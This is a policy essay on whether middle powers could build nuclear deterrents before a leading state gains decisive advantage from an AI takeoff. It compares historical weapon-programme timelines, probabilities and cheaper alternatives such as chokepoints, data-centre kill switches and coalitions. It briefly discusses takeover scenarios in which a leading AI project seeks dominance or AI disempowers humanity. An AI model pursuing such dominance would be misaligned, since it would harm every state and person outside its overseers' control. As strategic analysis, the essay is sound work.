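### Where the numbers come from

D was about three months for the United States and almost four years for the Soviet Union, counted from October 1941, when the MAUD Report reached both governments. The online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* adds the case of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, in which two years passed between a defector's revelations and the first foreign inspections. The essay suggests that an AI leader might only need to keep other governments passive for a few months.

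The best record for B is Hymans's list of seventeen dedicated programmes. It includes hardly any states with a long head start, so evidence about those states has to come mainly from engineers' advance estimates.

F is zero if doubt about a possible bomb is enough to deter the leader, one to five years for a few bombs on existing aircraft, and roughly six to sixteen years for a force that could survive an attack. Even those years may not be enough, because submarines and mobile missiles survive by moving and hiding, and Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI combined with space sensors, drones and hacked phones can now track such targets. Fearon doubts that anyone could track a whole arsenal at once.

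W is the least certain of the four, since forecasts of a takeoff's length run from a few months to decades.

Adding the terms slightly overstates the time the builder needs, because pilots can train and engineers can adapt aircraft while the fissile material accumulates. But the sum assumes that nothing goes wrong.

### One year, five years and twenty years

The window might last one year if AI research took off within one company and the leader quickly found a military use for the result. It could last five years if the takeoff were slower, or if a fast takeoff were followed by several years of building factories and weapons. It could last twenty years if the takeoff had to wait for new chip plants and robots.

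The table shows how many of Hymans's programmes would have succeeded within each window. The last two columns add two years to every build time: a year for deciding and a year for getting a few bombs onto existing aircraft.

| Window | All 17 programmes | The 10 begun since 1970 | All 17, two years added | The 10 since 1970, two years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 3 (18%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (6%) | 0 |
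| 20 years | 9 (53%) | 2 (20%) | 9 (53%) | 2 (20%) |

The extra two years make little difference if the window is long, though Pakistan, which took eighteen years to build its first weapon, would only just finish in time. If the window is five years, the extra two years rule out the Soviet Union and South Africa, and only the wartime United States would still finish in time.

Two years is also a low estimate, because in that time the state could build only a handful of bombs, which the leader might destroy on the ground. If the state needs a force that can survive an attack, and spends one year deciding and six years building it, seven of the seventeen programmes fit into twenty years, including only one of the later ten, South Africa's. If the force takes sixteen years to build, the United States' programme is again the only one that fits.

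Seventeen cases are too few for precise percentages. Three successes in seventeen are compatible with an underlying rate between about 4 and 43 percent. The twenty-year share also depends on how one counts the programmes that stopped. It is 53 percent if they count as failed and 67 percent under the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats them as unfinished. The lower figure suits a middle power better, because such a state would also face the pressures that stopped South Korea and Libya.

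The takeoff forecasts make the long window less likely than its equal place in the table suggests. Lifland gives a 60 percent chance that the passage from an automated coder to superintelligence takes less than three years. If the window were as long as that passage, no programme on the list would fit into the shorter cases once the two years are added. Even if every other case left a full twenty years, the chance of success would be

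0.4 × 9/17 ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. This calculation is too pessimistic if the leader needs years to build weapons after reaching superintelligence. It is too optimistic in supposing that a takeoff of more than three years gives twenty.

### Three kinds of state

An average over Iraq, Britain and Yugoslavia is a poor guide to how long Japan would take to build a weapon, because the time depends heavily on a state's starting point. Engineers have estimated build times by starting point, and the table below starts from the 1977 estimates by Wohlstetter's team.

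Such estimates have tended to be too short. South Africa, Pakistan and India all took roughly twice as long as forecast, so doubling the estimate is a reasonable but crude correction. Intelligence services have overestimated how long foreign programmes would take, as with the Soviet bomb, but that was because they lacked information that a government would have about its own programme.

For a state with no nuclear industry, past programmes are a better guide than the doubled estimate. Of the two later programmes that began without even a research reactor, North Korea's took 29 years and Libya's failed after 33. The table therefore gives a range for such a state, with the doubled estimate as its lower end.

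| Starting point | Engineers' estimate | Corrected build time | Total with two years added | 1-year window | 5-year window | 20-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear industry | at least 6 years | 12 to 29 years, if it succeeds | 14 to 31 years | Too late | Too late | In time only if it does well |
| Advanced civil industry | 4 years | 8 years | 10 years | Too late | Too late | In time |
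| Fissile material at hand | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | Too late | In time by a year | In time |

The result for the middle row holds even without the doubling, because four years plus two already exceeds a five-year window. Reed and Stillman's "less than three years", taken at face value, would barely fit, but no country has ever built a first weapon that quickly.

In the five-year case, only a state that already has fissile material has a chance of building a weapon in time, and that chance is slim. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, call Japan the clearest example of a country that has kept itself close to a bomb without building one. Yet Japanese officials reportedly estimated that a warhead small enough for a missile would take three to five years. Adding a year for the decision brings the total to four to six years, and anything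 more than five is too late.

Even for the best-placed state, the comparison becomes unfavorable if it needs a survivable force. If F is six to sixteen years, a state with material at hand would need nine to nineteen years, and one with a civil nuclear industry would need fifteen to twenty-five.

### Wartime speed and interference

Most of the seventeen governments were not racing anyone. A government that thought it had five years to save its independence would presumably try harder, so the historical shares may understate its chance of building a weapon in time.

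The best published estimate of how much time rushing saves comes from Harney's project schedule, in which a crash programme takes about a quarter less time. If every programme except the American and Soviet ones, which were already rushed, had been shortened by that much, Britain and France would also have finished within five years, raising the total from three of seventeen to five. With the two years for deciding and fielding added, the United States would still be the only state to finish in time. If rushing had halved the build times, four of the seventeen would have done so. Nothing in the record suggests that rushing alone saves that much time, and Hymans thinks pressure from a frightened leader can slow a project down.

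Help from AI would greatly shorten the weapon-building times in the table only if it sped up the construction of large plants. An AI leader with better models could also use that help to build its own weapons and defences.

Interference could well delay the builder. Outside powers ended four of the ten programmes begun since 1970 (South Korea, Libya, Iraq and Syria) and have repeatedly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A state that already has fissile material has one year to spare in a five-year window. Two attacks could use up that year if each set the state back by the three to nine months that American intelligence thinks Iran lost in June 2025. If the attacker also destroyed the stockpile, the state would be in the position shown in the table's middle row and need six more years.

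A long window doesn't solve this problem, because it also gives the leader more time to interfere. A state that needs ten years to build a weapon has to survive ten years of sanctions, sabotage and possible air raids by an opponent whose AI keeps improving. The assumption of non-interference is hardest to believe in the twenty-year column, even though that column seems to leave plenty of time.

### Has the window already opened?

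The test starts the clock at a sign that another state could act on, but AI has no equivalent of a nuclear detonation, which happens on a particular day and leaves radioactive dust. Delaney considers even recursive self-improvement a fuzzy red line. Most of the people who would notice a sign first work for the AI companies. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that knowledge of what new models can and can't do is concentrated in a few laboratories, which leaves even their own governments dependent on them.

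In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps treats this long period of uncertainty as the main danger. States that can't judge each other's capabilities or intentions may miscalculate, and she thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because everyone would share the same expectations. Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the danger. For a would-be nuclear power, openness would help by shortening D, since ministers would know sooner, but speed would hurt by shortening W, probably by more.

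Suppose a government took METR's November 2026 finding about Anthropic as the first sign and began deliberating immediately. By the corrected estimates, it would have a few deliverable bombs in late 2030 if it already had fissile material, or in late 2036 if it had a civil nuclear industry. If it had neither, it would not have them before 2040.

Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if the leading laboratories are right that larger models will keep improving at a predictable rate, though he adds that it is "not a given". Kwa's simple model projects that AI will do 99 percent of AI research by about 2032 but gives no estimate of what follows. On dates like these, the state best placed to build a nuclear weapon might just finish in time, and the others would not. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, no state would finish in time unless the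 leader in AI then needed several years to build weapons.

The window might also never close. Matan Chorev of the research organisation RAND says in a Homeland Security News Wire interview, *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, that major powers will find it harder than they hoped to turn an AI advantage into dominance, because they will still depend on others for resources, parts and markets. Bracken says that no technical advantage lasts very long before rivals copy or offset it. A middle power in such a world would have enough time to build a bomb but much less reason to want one. Its position would still be uncomfortable, because Chorev also expects the gap between the great powers and everyone else to grow.

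### Starting before the takeoff

A state doesn't have to wait for a sign. If it begins early, the head start it needs is

head start = (D + B + F) − W

With a one-year window, a state with fissile material at hand needs a head start of three years, one with a civil nuclear industry needs nine, and one with neither needs at least thirteen. With a five-year window, the first state needs no head start, the second needs five years, and the third needs at least nine.

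Because a state would have to start years before a takeoff, whether it has a weapon in time depends mainly on how early it foresees the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff begins in 2027 and the window lasts a year. A country with a civil nuclear industry would have had to start in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. No government could have justified starting then by pointing to AI. A government that starts now is betting that the takeoff will be late or slow. That bet is reasonable, but it is a strange one for a government that acts because it fears a takeoff soon.

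An early start also means more years in which to be caught. At the lowest risk of detection in Allison and Herzog's model, 10 percent a year, an eight-year programme has a 43 percent chance of staying hidden to the end. A government caught before any takeoff could not cite an emergency as its reason, and would look like any other state breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A state might start building a bomb early for reasons unrelated to AI. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, think it likely that American promises to defend allies will lose credibility whatever happens, and that the alliances will become less durable. An ally that armed itself for this reason might happen to have a bomb before it needed one against an AI leader, but arming would also hasten the end of the alliance.

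### The case for a bomb as insurance

Forethought's advice to maintain a second-strike capability is part of a larger plan. Middle powers would keep as much economic and military weight as they can while AI improves, then use it to demand that the AI leader design its superintelligence to refuse to crush other countries. A nuclear force gives the leader a reason to listen. Forethought also warns that the longer middle powers wait, the less leverage they will have.

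Britain and France already have nuclear weapons, so their build time is zero and following the advice would require little of them. Japan or Taiwan, which Forethought also has in mind, would have to build a first weapon, with everything the tables show that to involve.

Some participants in online debates about AI expect middle powers to feel strong pressure to acquire weapons of mass destruction anyway. Their main argument is that a state could probably build powerful weapons, and systems that fire automatically if an enemy destroys its government, for much less than an AI industry of its own would cost, especially if it can steal American or Chinese models. They think the temptation will be greatest if governments fear losing their sovereignty more than they fear AI killing everyone. A state would also have to give up some sovereignty to join a coalition, while it would have sole control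 of its own bomb.

The argument about cost is fair if the alternative to a bomb is a fully independent European digital industry, which would take $300 billion and a decade according to an estimate cited by Ward-Jackson and McBride. But there are less ambitious alternatives, and the argument leaves out the cost of sanctions or an attack, which could be many times the cost of the weapons.

The usual fallback, siding with a superpower, is also weak. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls it the "Vassal's Wager". The patron has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war, and even then the client would have no recourse if the patron later ignored its sovereignty. Chatham House, the London research institute, is less pessimistic about alliances but agrees that siding with a superpower is a bet rather than a hedge. A government that distrusts its patron will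 find its own nuclear weapon attractive, if only because the patron can't take it away by cancelling a contract.

Ukraine is a large part of why people feel this way. In a newspaper column, *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, Jagannathan (2026) asks whether Russia would have attacked if Ukraine had kept the nuclear weapons on its territory after the Cold War. Nobody can answer that. Ukraine also would have been keeping weapons it already had on its territory, so its case offers little help to a state that would have to build them during a crisis.

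Whether the insurance is worth buying depends on four quantities:

chance of needing it × chance that it works × loss prevented > cost

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives one writer's guesses about whether a single country will end up dominant. The essay puts the chance that the leading AI project tries to dominate everyone else at two in three, and the chance that such an attempt ends with AI destroying or disempowering humanity at three in four. A nuclear deterrent would not help against that outcome. The remaining chance, that one country ends up dominant, is about 17 percent. If the chance that the bomb works is three in seventeen, the historical share for a five-year window, the chance of both is about 3 percent. The loss prevented would then have to be more than thirty times the cost for the bomb to be worth building.

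If the bomb could also discourage the attempt at dominance, the first number would rise to two in three and the ratio would fall to between eight and nine. A single small arsenal seems unlikely to discourage it. A head start would improve the second number but add to the cost.

Ministers might accept even the worse ratio if the loss were their country's independence and the cost were only money. But the two sides of the inequality are linked. An air campaign, or an embargo that stopped the power stations, would inflict part of the loss that the bomb is supposed to prevent, years earlier and with much greater certainty.

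### Attack, sanctions and imitation

Iran is the current example of a state attacked for being close to a bomb. Jagannathan notes that the American war there was "ostensibly intended" to deny Iran highly enriched uranium, and cites it as evidence that even the United States can't easily defeat a determined government. That offers some reassurance to a regime that mainly wants to survive, but little to a democracy, where voters would blame their ministers for such a war.

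Industrial democracies are more exposed than Iran to economic pressure, and the AI leader could put pressure on them in new ways. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing most pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. A country that had built its armed forces and ministries around American chips, models and satellites could lose all of them soon after its nuclear programme was discovered, and so fall further behind in AI, the technology it feared.

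One new nuclear state might also lead to several. If Japan armed itself because of an American AI lead, South Korea would face the same lead and a nuclear-armed neighbour. Forethought, which wants middle powers to be stronger, concedes that a world with more strong states is more likely to go to war and less able to contain dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Jagannathan replies in effect that the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945 has not led to nuclear war. But those weapons spread over decades, which gave each new owner time to learn. Several governments racing to build a bomb before a takeoff would all have inexperienced officers, vulnerable weapons and reason to expect an attack at the same time.

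### Cheaper forms of insurance

A state can shorten the time it would need to build a weapon without deciding to build one. By the corrected estimates, a state that already has fissile material needs six years less than one with only a civil nuclear industry, and it can acquire the material under inspection and within the treaty, as Japan has. It loses nothing by doing so if the takeoff never comes. But neighbours will suspect that the plants are meant for weapons, and the plants take years to build, so a state that began now would be no better off if the window closed in 2030.

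Most of the other proposals are meant to make the AI leader need the middle power. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend finding a chokepoint, meaning a step in the AI supply chain that the leader can't easily replace. They consider this valuable in almost every future they examine, and most valuable in the one they think most dangerous for middle powers, where AI progresses quickly and the best systems are far better than anything freely available. Forethought suggests that suppliers could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States refuses them its best AI. This would be a drastic step for an ally, but unlike a nuclear programme, the leverage already exists in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which could use it within weeks.

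A country that starts building a new chokepoint today might wait as long for leverage as it would for a nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy and his co-authors cite Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a bet that paid off, but Taiwan made that investment in the early 1980s. A country building a chokepoint would at least earn money in the meantime, and other states would not bomb its factories over a treaty violation.

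Agreements on access are quicker to get but easier to lose. In 2026 Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, though it later lifted the order. To reduce this risk, Forethought proposes that allies host the data centres at home, buy large stakes in the companies, and use so much American AI that cutting them off would hurt the supplier. Later, it would have allies demand kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

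A kill switch would partly serve as a deterrent without requiring fissile material, but it needs the leader's consent, and a leader about to gain a decisive advantage has little reason to give it. The leader's data centres abroad are easier to reach than those at home. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Iran was already at war with the United States, but a country still at peace would start a war by launching such strikes.

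Ward-Jackson and McBride apply the idea of latency to AI itself. They want a group of European countries to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly if they lose access to the best ones. The group would adapt open-weight models in a permanent laboratory, share data and computing power, keep skilled people at home, practise switching between suppliers and agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis. This would keep hospitals and ministries running through a cut-off like the one in June 2026, but it would not stop a superintelligent opponent. It therefore protects against a smaller loss than a bomb does, and is far cheaper.

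The last option is to act together. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that collectively they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further, proposing a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members, then escalate to sanctions and full economic isolation if those countries crossed agreed limits in their research. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence.

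The proposal would also take time to carry out. Economic pressure might work early on, but a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence could decide to endure an embargo for a year or two. Treaties on this scale have usually taken years to negotiate, so a one-year window would be too short for the coalition, as it would be for building a bomb. In a five-year window, the coalition has one clear advantage over a national nuclear programme, because if it slows the leader's research, W gets longer for everyone.
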